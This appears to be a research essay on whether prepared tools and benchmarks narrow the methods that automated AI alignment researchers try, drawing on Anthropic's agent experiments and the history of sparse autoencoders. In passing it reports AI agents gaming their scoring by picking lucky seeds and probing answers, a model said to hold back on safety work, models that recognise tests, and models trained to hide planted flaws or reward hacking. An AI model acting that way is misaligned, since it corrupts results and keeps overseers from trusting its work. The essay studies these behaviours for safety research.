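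*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) is the standard benchmark for SAEs on real language models. Several of its metrics are computed by switching off the SAE features most closely linked to a concept and testing whether a classifier can still detect that concept. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that baseline methods outperform SAEs on several tasks. An agent could therefore spend months raising an SAE's score on a task where another method works better.

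An agent that raises scores on SAE benchmarks might not be making better SAEs. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of the evaluations. In one of them, at one setting, the same SAE scored 0.094 on average over repeated tests, and two SAEs would have to differ by 0.083 for single tests to reliably tell them apart. Chanin also trained four variants of one SAE design three times each, changing only the random seed. On several metrics, each seed produced a different winner. Chanin points out that researchers then build on whichever variant won. An early accident can therefore affect a lot of later work, as in Arthur's model of adoption. An agent that runs thousands of such comparisons will pick many variants that won by luck.

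Critics of the existing benchmarks also use the prepared assets. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) proposes a new way to judge SAEs, and its tests include all 252 SAEs from the SAEBench collection, which cover seven designs, three sizes, two language models and six levels of sparsity. Retraining them all would have been wasteful, but having so many SAEs ready to download makes a paper about evaluating SAEs much easier to write than one about evaluating something else.

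Project lists have a more direct effect, since they determine which questions the AI works on. Chanin steered Claude by adding ideas to the task file and removing them, and found it very good at carrying out an idea once given a hint, but was less sure that it would have thought of many of those ideas itself. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that Anthropic has far more promising research directions than researchers to pursue them, so the first agents could spend a long time on questions that people had already chosen.

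Limits on time and computing power exclude slow methods. SAEBench's designers required each SAE's evaluation to finish within one to two hours. Chanin used artificial data for Claude's experiments partly because a proper test of one change on real language models can easily cost more than $1,000. Results on artificial data do not perfectly predict results on real models. Claude's LISTA method seemed to break on real models with its original setting, and with a gentler setting Chanin could not distinguish its effect from noise.

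Funding rules can have the same result. Hobbhahn imagines a small organisation with $2.5 million to automate one safety idea. It would spend $400,000 on a final series of runs, each costing twice as much as the one before, from about $6,300 to $200,000. If the results improved predictably, the funder would pay for larger runs. If not, the organisation would close or try again on a similar budget. A method that needed three years of theory before it scaled at all would fail this test, even if it was the right method. In 2025 Sharkey described parameter decomposition as not yet scalable or robust enough, which suggests that it would have failed the test then.

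Records of past research can narrow the search. If developers train models on them, the records will add to the prominence RLHF and SAEs already have in published work. An agent also reads its own records as it works. Claude could see the reports from its earlier experiments, and Chanin noticed that it kept building on the first things that seemed to work until someone nudged it elsewhere. Chanin suggests hiding the old reports or generating ideas in a separate session. But full records could also broaden the search, because they would include failed attempts and researchers' reasons for giving up on an idea, which papers tend to leave out.

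The benchmark is probably the hardest of these constraints to escape. An agent can write missing code, and Claude went to the literature for ideas that were not on its list, but an agent cannot get a score for a method whose output the benchmark cannot process. This conclusion is inferred from how the assets work. Only ablations, which are experiments that remove one input at a time, can show how much each input matters to a real agent.

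### Assets for one method and assets for many

Prepared assets differ in how closely they are tied to one method. An SAE training library is useful only to people who train SAEs, while a language model with a known hidden flaw can be used to test almost any method for finding flaws.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models of the second kind for *AuditBench*. They trained each model to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and then trained it not to confess. The models cover every combination of the 14 behaviours, two ways of instilling them and two ways of discouraging confession. An investigator agent can chat with a model and, in most of the tests, use one extra tool, which can be an SAE or something completely different. The agent then makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeds if any is right.

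With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tools, which had a second model write many varied prompts, raised that to between 51.6% and 58.0%. SAEs helped little on any type of model. SAEBench could not have produced this result, because it compares SAEs mainly with one another.

AuditBench is not perfectly neutral between methods. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, failed to use good evidence that some tools produced, so the tools might rank differently with a better agent. They also planted the flaws themselves, and a method that is excellent at finding planted flaws might be poor at finding those that arise in ordinary training.

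In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Marks argues for a suite of such test models. Researchers who audit models for hidden flaws would then have the clear job of building tools that raise an agent's success rate. In the comments, the AI researcher Richard Ngo strongly disagreed. He thinks great science develops new concepts that nobody can compare numerically with the old ones, and that a bad metric is worse than none because it misleads people. On this view, the larger an advance, the harder it is to say beforehand which problems it should solve. Marks agreed about bad metrics but replied that solving a problem no one else can is a good way to show that an insight is real.

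Ngo's objection seems much stronger against SAEBench than against AuditBench. Someone with a new theory of how networks compute could build a tool from it, give the tool to AuditBench's investigator agent and see whether it helps, without using any of the concepts behind SAEs. The objection still applies to AuditBench for theories that would change what counts as a flaw or take years to produce a tool.

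Most assets fall between these two. Software that schedules experiments on GPUs works with almost any method. Pairs of answers labeled with human preferences can be used for both RLHF and direct preference optimization, but are of little use to someone who thinks comparing answers is the wrong way to train a model. An asset can therefore be neutral only relative to a particular set of methods.

### The case for preparing anyway

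None of this shows that laboratories should wait. If the critical period is as short as Hobbhahn fears, they will have little time to build assets once it begins. Some of the work, such as improving hardware and physical security, can take months or years however many agents are available. One commenter on Hobbhahn's post, who was raising money to automate safety research, thought the necessary infrastructure could take more than two years to set up.

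Some safety work also has to be done before other work can rely on it. A model that recognises a test may behave well only for the test, so Hobbhahn wants developers to have ways of measuring or reducing that awareness before they rely on tests of alignment. They also need evidence that a monitor is trustworthy before they use it to supervise other safety research. A laboratory that leaves all of this until the agents arrive will have to do the steps one after another while more capable models are in training.

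Leaving agents idle also wastes research time. If a laboratory could run a thousand research agents but spent six months building an environment for them first, it would lose 500 agent-years of work. Hobbhahn argues that the next model will then be less safe than it could have been, because its developers could have used the results of that work.

Agents without prepared safety tools would also be steered. They have been trained on far more ordinary machine-learning code than interpretability code, and frmsaul notes that companies already have benchmarks for automated capabilities research. If nobody builds similar benchmarks for safety, agents will probably improve faster at making models more capable than at safety research. A safety benchmark could also reveal a model that holds back on safety work, as OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra doing.

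These are good reasons to prepare, but they apply to neutral assets at least as much as to SAE libraries. Neutral assets can be slow to build, however. Marks estimates that building an earlier model with a hidden objective took 8 to 12 months of staff time, and guesses that another of similar quality would now take 1.5 to 3 months. By contrast, Claude could train and score a new SAE in about 20 minutes. A laboratory in a hurry will be tempted to prepare whatever it can finish first.

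## What automated alignment researchers have tried so far

The second premise is that agents left alone converge on familiar methods and keep using them even when better ones are available. If agents readily switched to something better, narrow tools would do little damage. Anthropic researchers have published two large experiments with automated alignment researchers that bear on both parts of this premise, because they recorded what the agents tried as well as how well it worked.

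### Nine agents and a weak teacher

Wen and colleagues gave their agents a problem called weak-to-strong supervision. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and the experiment simulates this with two language models. A small, weak model labels a set of examples and gets many wrong. A stronger model then has to learn the task from those labels without copying the mistakes. In the main dataset, each example was a pair of chat replies, and the task was to predict which one people preferred.

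The score is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% if it trained on correct labels. A method that gets the strong model to 65% has a PGR of 0.25, and one that gets it to 79% has a PGR of 0.95.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6, then worked in parallel and shared their findings and code. They reached 0.97 within five days, or 800 agent-hours, for about $18,000.

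The comparison favors the agents because they could invent methods while the people were tuning existing ones, and they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Some agents used the unlimited scoring to cheat. They trained with many random seeds and kept the run that scored best, or tried both possible answers to a test question to see which raised the score.

The agents' best method also worked on two new datasets, in mathematics and coding. Another method worked on mathematics but failed on coding. Wen and colleagues then applied a method with a PGR of 0.78 to Claude Sonnet 4.0 in Anthropic's production training system. The gain was half a point, which was within the noise. They had tried only one way of eliciting the larger model's preferences, and they suspect that the resulting signal was too weak. They also say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the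 particular data and models the agents worked with.

The most useful part of the study for the lock-in argument compares two teams of nine agents. In one team, each agent started with a different, loosely worded research direction. In the other, the agents chose their own directions. Claude sorted every proposal into one of eleven families, such as self-training, data filtering, ensembles and "other". The agents that chose their own directions soon concentrated on a few families, including self-training. The team with assigned directions stayed spread across more families, improved faster and finished with a higher score.

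Wen and colleagues measured the spread by Shannon entropy. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of proposals in each family, then

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

H is 0.14 bits when one family has 98% of the proposals and another has 2%, and log₂ 11, or 3.46 bits, when eleven families have equal shares. Raising 2 to the power of H gives the equivalent number of equally popular families, which is 1.1 in the first case and 11 in the second. Nine agents with one idea each can cover at most nine families at any moment, so their highest possible H was log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits.

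Entropy measures spread only across predefined categories, and all eleven here are ways to train a good student model from a bad teacher. A team could therefore reach maximum entropy without questioning how people had framed the problem, and a fundamentally new approach would count as one more entry under "other".

Arthur's model of adoption suggests two explanations for the crowding. Copies of one model may start with the same preferences, or early successes may make one method more attractive to all of them. Some of Wen and colleagues' development runs point to shared preferences. In these runs, Claude wrote a large pool of specific research ideas in advance, and the pool was skewed towards directions such as self-training before any experiment could have rewarded them. Further rounds of sampling and debate reduced the skew but didn't remove it, and agents that worked from the pool did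 much worse than agents given only a loose direction.

The agents also did worse with prescribed workflows. In some development runs they had to propose an idea, plan it, write the code, run a quick test, train in full and analyse the results, always in that order. They did better with no set procedure, because they could check a doubtful assumption with a small test before starting a full training run. Wen and colleagues did not repeat these comparisons at full scale. If the result holds, it supports the first premise more than the second, since the narrowing came from the people who wrote the workflow.

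### Ten alignment failures and 1,601 methods

A larger experiment followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents work on ten known problems, including sycophancy, jailbreaks, deception and power seeking. For each problem, they chose a small open model that had it and assigned a team of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to work on it.

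Four other agents first searched the literature and wrote a shared survey, with instructions for reproducing each method they found. Each of the five research agents then worked in a loop. It read the survey and the team's leaderboard, searched the web, picked a method and wrote a short paper describing it. After an automated check of the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and received a score. A full run lasted up to 48 hours.

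The evaluator scored each method on three to five benchmarks. It calculated the percentage of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method closed on each benchmark, then took the geometric mean. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks but none of it on a third therefore scores zero, while one that closes 40% on all three scores 40%. The researchers excluded methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities and did not let agents copy answers from a more capable model.

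For all ten problems, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the problems. On average, the agents outscored the best human idea after 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers had up to eight hours for each idea but could not revise it after seeing a result, and the agents' score is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores.

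Within each problem, the agents' methods were very similar. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods used self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own better answers. For example, a model might say without pressure that the capital of Australia is Canberra, then train on that answer in conversations where the user insists on Sydney. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, mostly direct preference optimization. If the remaining methods for each problem belonged to a single family, the entropy across method families would be 0.14 bits for sycophancy and 0.29 bits for power seeking.

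Claude's favoured technique varied from problem to problem. Chen and colleagues attribute the uniformity within each problem to the dominant literature on it. The sycophancy methods, for example, built on a 2023 paper about training with synthetic data.

Although the agents converged, they still changed methods during the run. On jailbreaks and on concealing uncertainty, they began mainly with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers. Around the middle of the run, they switched to preference optimization because it was scoring better. This counts against any version of the second premise on which agents stick with whatever they tried first. But both techniques are standard, so the agents changed methods within a paradigm.

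On every problem, the agents' methods also grew more complicated as the run went on, with extra terms in the training objective and more data-filtering steps. When Chen and colleagues compared methods from the same stage of a run, the link between complexity and score shrank towards zero or reversed.

Some of the later gains may have made little difference outside the benchmarks. For each of two problems, Chen and colleagues took four methods from different points on the leaderboard and tested them with Petri, an automated auditor that generates new scenarios and rates the model's worst behaviour from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. On prompt injection, the rating fell from 7.8 for a method near the bottom to 2.5 for a mid-ranked one and 2.1 for the winner. On deception, the mid-ranked method scored 5.4 and the winner 5.7. Eight methods are too few to show that progress had flattened, and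 the small target models may have had little room left to improve.

### What happened when people narrowed or widened the search

In a separate test on sycophancy, Chen and colleagues restricted what the agents could change. An automated check rejected any proposal that broke the restriction.

| What the agents could use | Best score |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on unmodified public data | 6.0% |
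| Supervised fine-tuning on any data they could build | 4.5% |
| The same, plus a term that pulls the model towards a frozen copy of itself | 18.7% |
| Any training method | 26.4% |

The agents with free choice of data but a fixed training objective proposed more methods than any other team and still came last. Their score rose slowly to 4.5%, and nothing in that run indicated that a different objective could reach more than five times as much. This is close to what critics of preparation fear, but the agents kept the fixed objective because the rules required it. When the researchers permitted the extra term, 84% of the methods that passed the capability check used it. Each row is a single run on one small model, so the gap between the first two means little.

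Chen and colleagues also tried to widen the search by starting 30 runs from one human proposal each. They told the agents to implement the proposal faithfully, build on it, and drop it if something else was clearly better after a fair trial. These runs did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own starting point.

Giving each agent in a team a different human idea did not help either. On jailbreaks, the researchers ran three kinds of team seven times each: teams with five different ideas, teams that shared one idea, and teams with no human ideas. Entropy began at 1.9 bits in the teams with five ideas and 1.5 in the teams that shared one, but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods. By the second half of the run, all the teams were near 0.4 bits out of a possible 3, equivalent to about 1.3 families. The teams with no human ideas finished slightly ahead, though well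 within the margin of error.

A novelty filter had a larger effect. For sycophancy and power seeking, the agents could train a model only if a judge, Claude Sonnet 5 with web search, rated their proposal surprising enough given the existing literature. The winning method's novelty rating rose from 39 to 64 out of 100 on sycophancy and from 42 to 66 on power seeking. On the benchmarks, the filtered search did better than the ordinary one on sycophancy and equally well on power seeking. In Petri's audits, the filtered search's method for reducing power seeking produced a much safer model than the ordinary search's method did. Its method for reducing sycophancy did worse than the ordinary one, and the resulting model was only slightly safer than the untrained model.

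Of the results in the two studies, the power-seeking result comes closest to supporting the whole second premise. Without the filter, the agents put 95% of their effort into one familiar family of methods. The same kind of agent found a method that was as good on the benchmarks and much better in the audit, but only when the filter blocked the obvious choices. The agents without the filter could not detect this difference because the audit was not part of their score. However, the result comes from one run on one problem, and the sycophancy result suggests the opposite.

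### Where the convergence comes from

Chen and colleagues suggest that agents converge because of what they have read. If so, they would converge even without a prepared pipeline, which weakens the argument against preparation.

Chen and colleagues did test agents without the literature survey, again on sycophancy. With internet access switched off, agents that had the survey closed 29.4% of the gap, and agents without it closed 20.7%. Agents with both the survey and internet access closed only 23.3%, which fell to 17.1% when they couldn't see one another's results. Each score comes from a single run, and repeated runs of the same condition varied by more than the differences between these scores. The literature probably helps agents score well, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

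The comparison also doesn't test the explanation for the convergence, because it covers scores and not the variety of methods. Agents without a survey might have tried more varied methods, or they might have converged on the same techniques from memory. The survey was itself a prepared asset that turned papers into recipes with suggested settings, which makes a published method easier to try than an unpublished one.

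In the earlier study, Wen and colleagues gave the agents working code for several baseline methods, along with tools for training and running models. The baseline code may have drawn agents towards some families of methods. Claude's pool of ideas was also skewed, so the code was probably not the only cause of the crowding, but the researchers did not test this by removing the baselines.

An agent's design, and not just its underlying model, affects how varied its ideas are. *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé et al., 2025) compared two systems that both used OpenAI's o3 to enter machine-learning competitions. Two approaches, decision trees and convolutional networks, made up 70% of the first system's initial ideas. The second system's prompts asked for variety and showed the agent its earlier ideas, and it took the four most common approaches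 to make up 68% of its initial ideas. Prompts can therefore widen a search without any change to the model or the published literature.

People given the same task may not explore much more widely than the agents. Chen and colleagues' judges gave the best human ideas novelty ratings of 36 on sycophancy and 41 on power seeking, slightly below the ordinary agents' winning ideas. On deception, the best human proposal and the best agent's proposal were both built around training the model to give the answer it would have given without pressure. The human researchers had all published on the problem they chose, and had presumably read many of the same papers. A laboratory that kept using people for this work might have developed much the same methods, but later.

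### Whether a narrow search finds worse methods

A narrow search is a problem only if it misses something, and Chen and colleagues report that the breadth of their agents' search did not correlate with performance. Across the ten runs, average evenness (entropy divided by its maximum) stayed near 0.5 and drifted down slightly, while the best score so far kept rising. This is a weak test, because the best score so far can never fall. The agents reached about four-fifths of their final score in the first quarter of a run. Chen and colleagues call this quarter the exploratory phase, but by their own measure the search was only slightly broader then than later. Evenness also varied widely between teams. Most teams narrowed to one mechanism partway through, but those working on privacy, hallucination and reward hacking kept exploring to the end.

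Audran-Reiss and colleagues found a clearer benefit from diversity. They analysed 11,000 attempts at MLE-bench, a set of 75 competitions from the website Kaggle, and measured the entropy of the model types that agents planned to train. Higher entropy went with more medals (a correlation of 0.57). Stronger language models both proposed more varied ideas and won more medals, so the correlation alone is weak evidence that diversity caused the wins. The researchers therefore ran an experiment on 22 of the competitions, telling some agents to propose similar ideas. The share of attempts that won a medal fell from 45.5% to 38.6% with one search procedure, and from 47.0% to 38.6% with another.

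About half of that drop came from two competitions on text normalization. The agents with similar ideas kept trying to use the same language model, T5, and kept running out of time. Other agents also failed with T5, but they had tried something else too. Much of the benefit of diversity was therefore having an alternative when agents could not get their code to work, which should matter less as agents become better programmers. Audran-Reiss and colleagues suspect that varied ideas will matter more in future because they help agents explore the possible solutions, but their experiment could not separate this benefit from that of having an alternative.

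*FML-bench* (2026) reports no significant link between diversity and final performance for six research agents on 18 machine-learning tasks. Greedy search, which keeps building on the best result so far, tended to do better on tasks with many improvements to find, while broader strategies did better on tasks with few. This may be why assigned directions helped with weak-to-strong supervision but different human ideas did not help with jailbreaks. The researchers' best result with existing methods for weak-to-strong supervision was only 0.23, whereas agents working on jailbreaks could draw on well-developed techniques. The two experiments also differ in many other ways, including how specific the starting ideas were.

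If that pattern holds more generally, narrow search is a greater obstacle to finding a new paradigm than to solving the problems in these studies. Agents can find improvements to an established method one after another, but replacements for it are rare. The first steps towards a replacement also may not raise the score at all.

A larger or stronger team of agents doesn't necessarily bring more variety either. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues found that stronger, highly aligned models added less and less diversity when several agents generated ideas together. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) compares several systems for producing research ideas. The systems built to take a project from idea to paper produced the most feasible ideas, but one of them, The AI Scientist running on GPT-5.4, also produced the least original ones.

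### The limits of a fixed score

In both Anthropic studies, people chose the problem and defined success before the agents began. An agent could compare any two methods by their scores, and on jailbreaks the agents did so and switched methods. A change of paradigm often changes the measure of success, as parameter decomposition does for researchers used to judging sparse autoencoders by reconstruction error. These experiments show that agents converge, but because none of them offered the agents a better paradigm, they cannot show that agents would hold on to an old one.

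The score may also have been too narrow. When Chen and colleagues had a team work on a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap. The same method closed 2.0% of the gap on a second prompt-injection benchmark and made the model worse on a third (−11.9%). Adding benchmarks helped, but someone had to know which ones to add.

Limited compute also ruled out some approaches in advance. Reinforcement learning was rare among the 1,601 methods because each had only about 30 minutes on one GPU. Wen and colleagues found that it mostly failed on their small models, but think it might work on more capable ones. An agent that learned from these runs to avoid reinforcement learning would be wrong to apply that lesson to a large model.

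The most realistic test in either study gave the agent even less room to try a new method. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model, before it had received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the improved model scored 65% on an audit of the ten problems, while the version Anthropic released scored 72%. To keep the experiment cheap and fast, the researchers let the agent create training data but not propose new training methods. The result is impressive as pipeline automation, but it cannot show whether the agent would have chosen a different kind of training.

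In another, longer experiment, twelve agents spent a week reducing ten kinds of bad behaviour in a model with 72 billion parameters. They found their best acceptable method 80 hours before the end, and none of the next 112 submissions beat it. Some submissions scored higher but failed other checks, most often because the model had begun to refuse harmless requests. The experiment does not show whether the agents reached the limit of what was possible or only the limit of the methods they kept trying. Chen and colleagues say the final score of a similar run on a smaller model was not a demonstrated limit.

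Neither Anthropic study directly tested whether agents persist with an approach that starts badly. To test this, researchers could give agents a broad goal and two approaches, one with good tools and quick early gains, and another that performs worse for the first fifty attempts but much better after that. If the agents kept abandoning the slower approach even when they had enough time and computing power to develop it, that would be real evidence for the second premise.

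### Judging research without a score

Agents that work without a fixed score have to judge which direction is worth pursuing. They already judge experiments well when someone else has chosen the problem. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended machine-learning problems and had them design experiments for a separate coding agent to run. Twenty-four human experts attempted the same problems under the same arrangement. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The leading models' efficiency on this test has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

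Choosing between research proposals is a different skill, and models have been much worse at it. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and could then revise their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which the researchers strongly preferred one proposal and the scores differed by at least two points out of five. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the preference 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

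With so few pairs, each model's result is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, and almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the two proposals addressed different questions. Comparing such proposals is closer to the choice between research directions that matters for lock-in. On the full set, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, though both were among the leading models on general agent benchmarks.

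Both the human researchers and Fable 5 might do better with more effort. A commenter on *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and pointed out that Fable 5 had no web search and apparently wrote very little before answering. People also often disagreed with each other, with estimated agreement of only 53% before discussion and without filtering for confidence.

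A model could score low on this test by favouring low-risk extensions of existing work or by choosing ambitious proposals that would never succeed, so low scores do not show that models prefer familiar methods. A model could also score perfectly and still share any attachment that experienced safety researchers have to current methods, because the test uses those researchers' preferences as the correct answers.

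## How alignment research has changed course before: sparse autoencoders and RLHF

Alignment researchers have already turned away from methods that had good tools and many users, including sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and RLHF, the two techniques that critics of preparation name most often. Humans made these changes, so the history is weak evidence of how AI agents would behave. But the human researchers could give up the measure of success along with the method, which Anthropic's experiments with automated researchers did not allow.

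### How sparse autoencoders became popular

In October 2023, Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, which used an SAE to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer language model. The obvious next step was to try larger models. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made this one of its two main goals, alongside basic research on SAEs. In August 2024, the team released Gemma Scope, an open collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, so that other researchers could study features without training their own SAEs.

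Much of the research that followed tried to reduce reconstruction error at a given sparsity. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an SAE could do perfectly on this measure without explaining anything. With unlimited features, it could give every activation its own feature and reconstruct each one perfectly with only that feature active.

Their benchmark, SAEBench, showed a less extreme version of the problem in March 2025. Every pig is a mammal, so an SAE can represent a pig with one active feature instead of two by learning "pig" and "mammal other than a pig" rather than "pig" and "mammal". The sparsity penalty encourages this, but anyone using the second feature to find mammals will miss the pigs. Matryoshka SAEs, which nest smaller sets of features inside larger ones, are less prone to this error. They did slightly worse than other designs on the usual measures but much better at separating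 concepts, so an agent that kept only the changes that improved reconstruction would have discarded them.

### The comparison with linear probes

In the same month, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test based on detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, even when users had disguised it with a jailbreak. The test did not involve reconstruction, and they chose the task because it could be described without mentioning interpretability.

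The competing method was a linear probe, about the simplest classifier there is. It computes

score = w · a + b

where a is the model's activation, w contains one weight for each number in a, and b is a constant. Training on labelled prompts sets w and b. For the SAE version, the researchers trained a similar classifier on the strengths of only a few SAE features. They expected this to work better on unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier with fewer inputs has fewer chances to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

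They used 4,046 prompts for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 for the unfamiliar test. The prompts in the unfamiliar test came from different datasets and included new jailbreaks. Some prompts were decoys, such as a request to count the words in a harmful instruction.

The score was AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. A classifier that used a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. One that used about 20 features fit the training data and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but it was clearly worse on the unfamiliar set. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

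Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation. It scored 0.002 lower on familiar test prompts than a probe trained on the original activations, and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. The SAE apparently discarded information that the task needed.

The test was a little unfair to SAEs. While preparing the data, the researchers noticed an SAE feature for question marks that separated the two classes well, because only the harmless examples contained questions. They fixed the data, which helped the linear probe too. They also became less sure that even a perfect SAE should outperform the probe, since "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts.

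This result was only one of the reasons Smith and colleagues changed direction. Other groups had found SAEs disappointing for probing, for removing knowledge from models and for steering them. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple alternatives could match several apparent advantages of SAEs. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how the researchers had wanted SAEs to win, but promising results kept disappearing once they looked hard for a strong baseline. Smith and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs were a large step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they beat the alternatives. They gave basic SAE research lower priority and speculated that the field had invested too much in it.

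Investment in tools did not prevent this decision and probably made it easier. The SAEs in the test came from Gemma Scope, some with further training, so the team could check the method's usefulness without building everything from scratch. Three of the eight people who signed the report had also helped create SAEBench. They had as much reason as anyone to defend SAEs, and they knew how to test them properly.

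### What interpretability researchers did next

Some later work stayed close to SAEs. An SAE reconstructs the activation it receives, whereas a transcoder receives the input to part of a network and predicts that part's output. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* uses transcoders to build a more interpretable replacement for parts of an 18-layer model. Researchers can then draw an attribution graph, which shows how features contribute to one another and to the answer for a particular prompt. Anthropic released software for making these graphs in 2025 (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*). The explanations are still built from sparse features, and Smith and colleagues included transcoders among the methods they doubted would transform the field.

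Parameter decomposition, which takes apart a network's weights instead of its activations, was a larger change. Its first version was impractical because it needed too much compute and was too sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a version that needed less compute, but still tested it only on very small models. By April 2026, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) had decomposed a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters.

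Each part of their decomposition, called a subcomponent, is a matrix made by multiplying two lists of numbers. Deleting any combination of the subcomponents that an input does not need should barely change the output. Trying every combination is impossible, so the 2025 method tried random ones. The new method searches for the combination that changes the output most.

For example, suppose a decomposition labels 100 subcomponents as unnecessary for some input, but 50 of them each add 1 to the output and the other 50 each subtract 1. Deleting all of them changes nothing. Deleting a random half typically changes the output by about 5, because most of the changes cancel. An adversary would delete only the 50 that add 1, changing the output by 50 and showing that the label was wrong.

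Bushnaq and colleagues report that their method gives a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction than transcoders under standard training, with similarly interpretable parts. They also edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emotions. So at least some measures apply to both the old and new approaches, even though the two use different units to explain a model. But their model is about 400 times smaller than the largest one in Google DeepMind's current SAE collection, so a lab that needs to study a large model today still has a good reason to use SAEs.

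A third approach replaces the list of features with ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. They use reinforcement learning to reward descriptions that allow accurate reconstruction. Kantamneni had earlier led the study that found that simple alternatives worked as well as SAEs.

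This group also used a test from outside the method, in which an AI agent investigated a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known errors in reward models and hide that it was doing so. Agents with natural language autoencoders could find this root cause of the model's behavior without its training data, but SAEs did not reliably help. For example, they revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes, which corresponded to one of the errors, but no feature for the idea of exploiting a reward model.

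The new method's descriptions sometimes contain false details. The method also gave no further help to agents that could search only the text from the model's first stage of training, which already did well without it. It keeps the original objective of reconstructing activations, so it carries some risk of repeating the mistake that SAE researchers made.

Google DeepMind's team moved away from reconstruction altogether. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from around the start of December 2025, proposes choosing a safety problem, finding a task on today's models that tracks progress on it, and trying the simplest method first. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, uses Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example. The model had shown no misbehaviour in the existing alignment tests, partly because it recognised them as tests. Researchers found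 a direction associated with that awareness by comparing activations on two contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. SAEs did no better than this much simpler method.

### How much work on SAEs continues

SAE research continued. In December 2025, nine months after the team lowered its priority for basic SAE research, Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* introduced a much larger collection that covers every layer of ten Gemma 3 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. According to Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2*, the project stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) say they were responding to a surge of research that used SAEs.

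The collection could be a sign of lock-in, with existing users creating demand for more of the same tools, but it is at least as consistent with SAEs having become an ordinary tool that researchers could abandon. The team still considered SAEs useful for finding things inside a model that nobody had thought to look for, which a linear probe can't do because someone must first label examples. The collection also includes transcoders.

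Anthropic's researchers also still use SAEs. *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) calls them valuable for studying safety-related behaviour and describes a version that averages activations over a whole conversational turn. A judge model preferred this version's features as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. They were less useful for identifying which of ten turns they came from, with 74% accuracy against 95% for ordinary SAE features.

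Companies outside AI have also found uses for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026), which has two authors from the bank Capital One, uses SAE features to investigate why text classifiers make mistakes. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses these features to distinguish human writing from AI writing.

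Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies and found that the value of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) depends heavily on the task and the method they are compared with. In one benchmark for controlling which language a model writes in, a direction computed from ordinary activations scored 84.5, while one computed from SAE features scored 42.3. The two methods acted on different layers, which may explain part of the gap. In text classification, SAEs beat a baseline that used only the last token, but much of a similar advantage disappeared when the baseline used the whole text.

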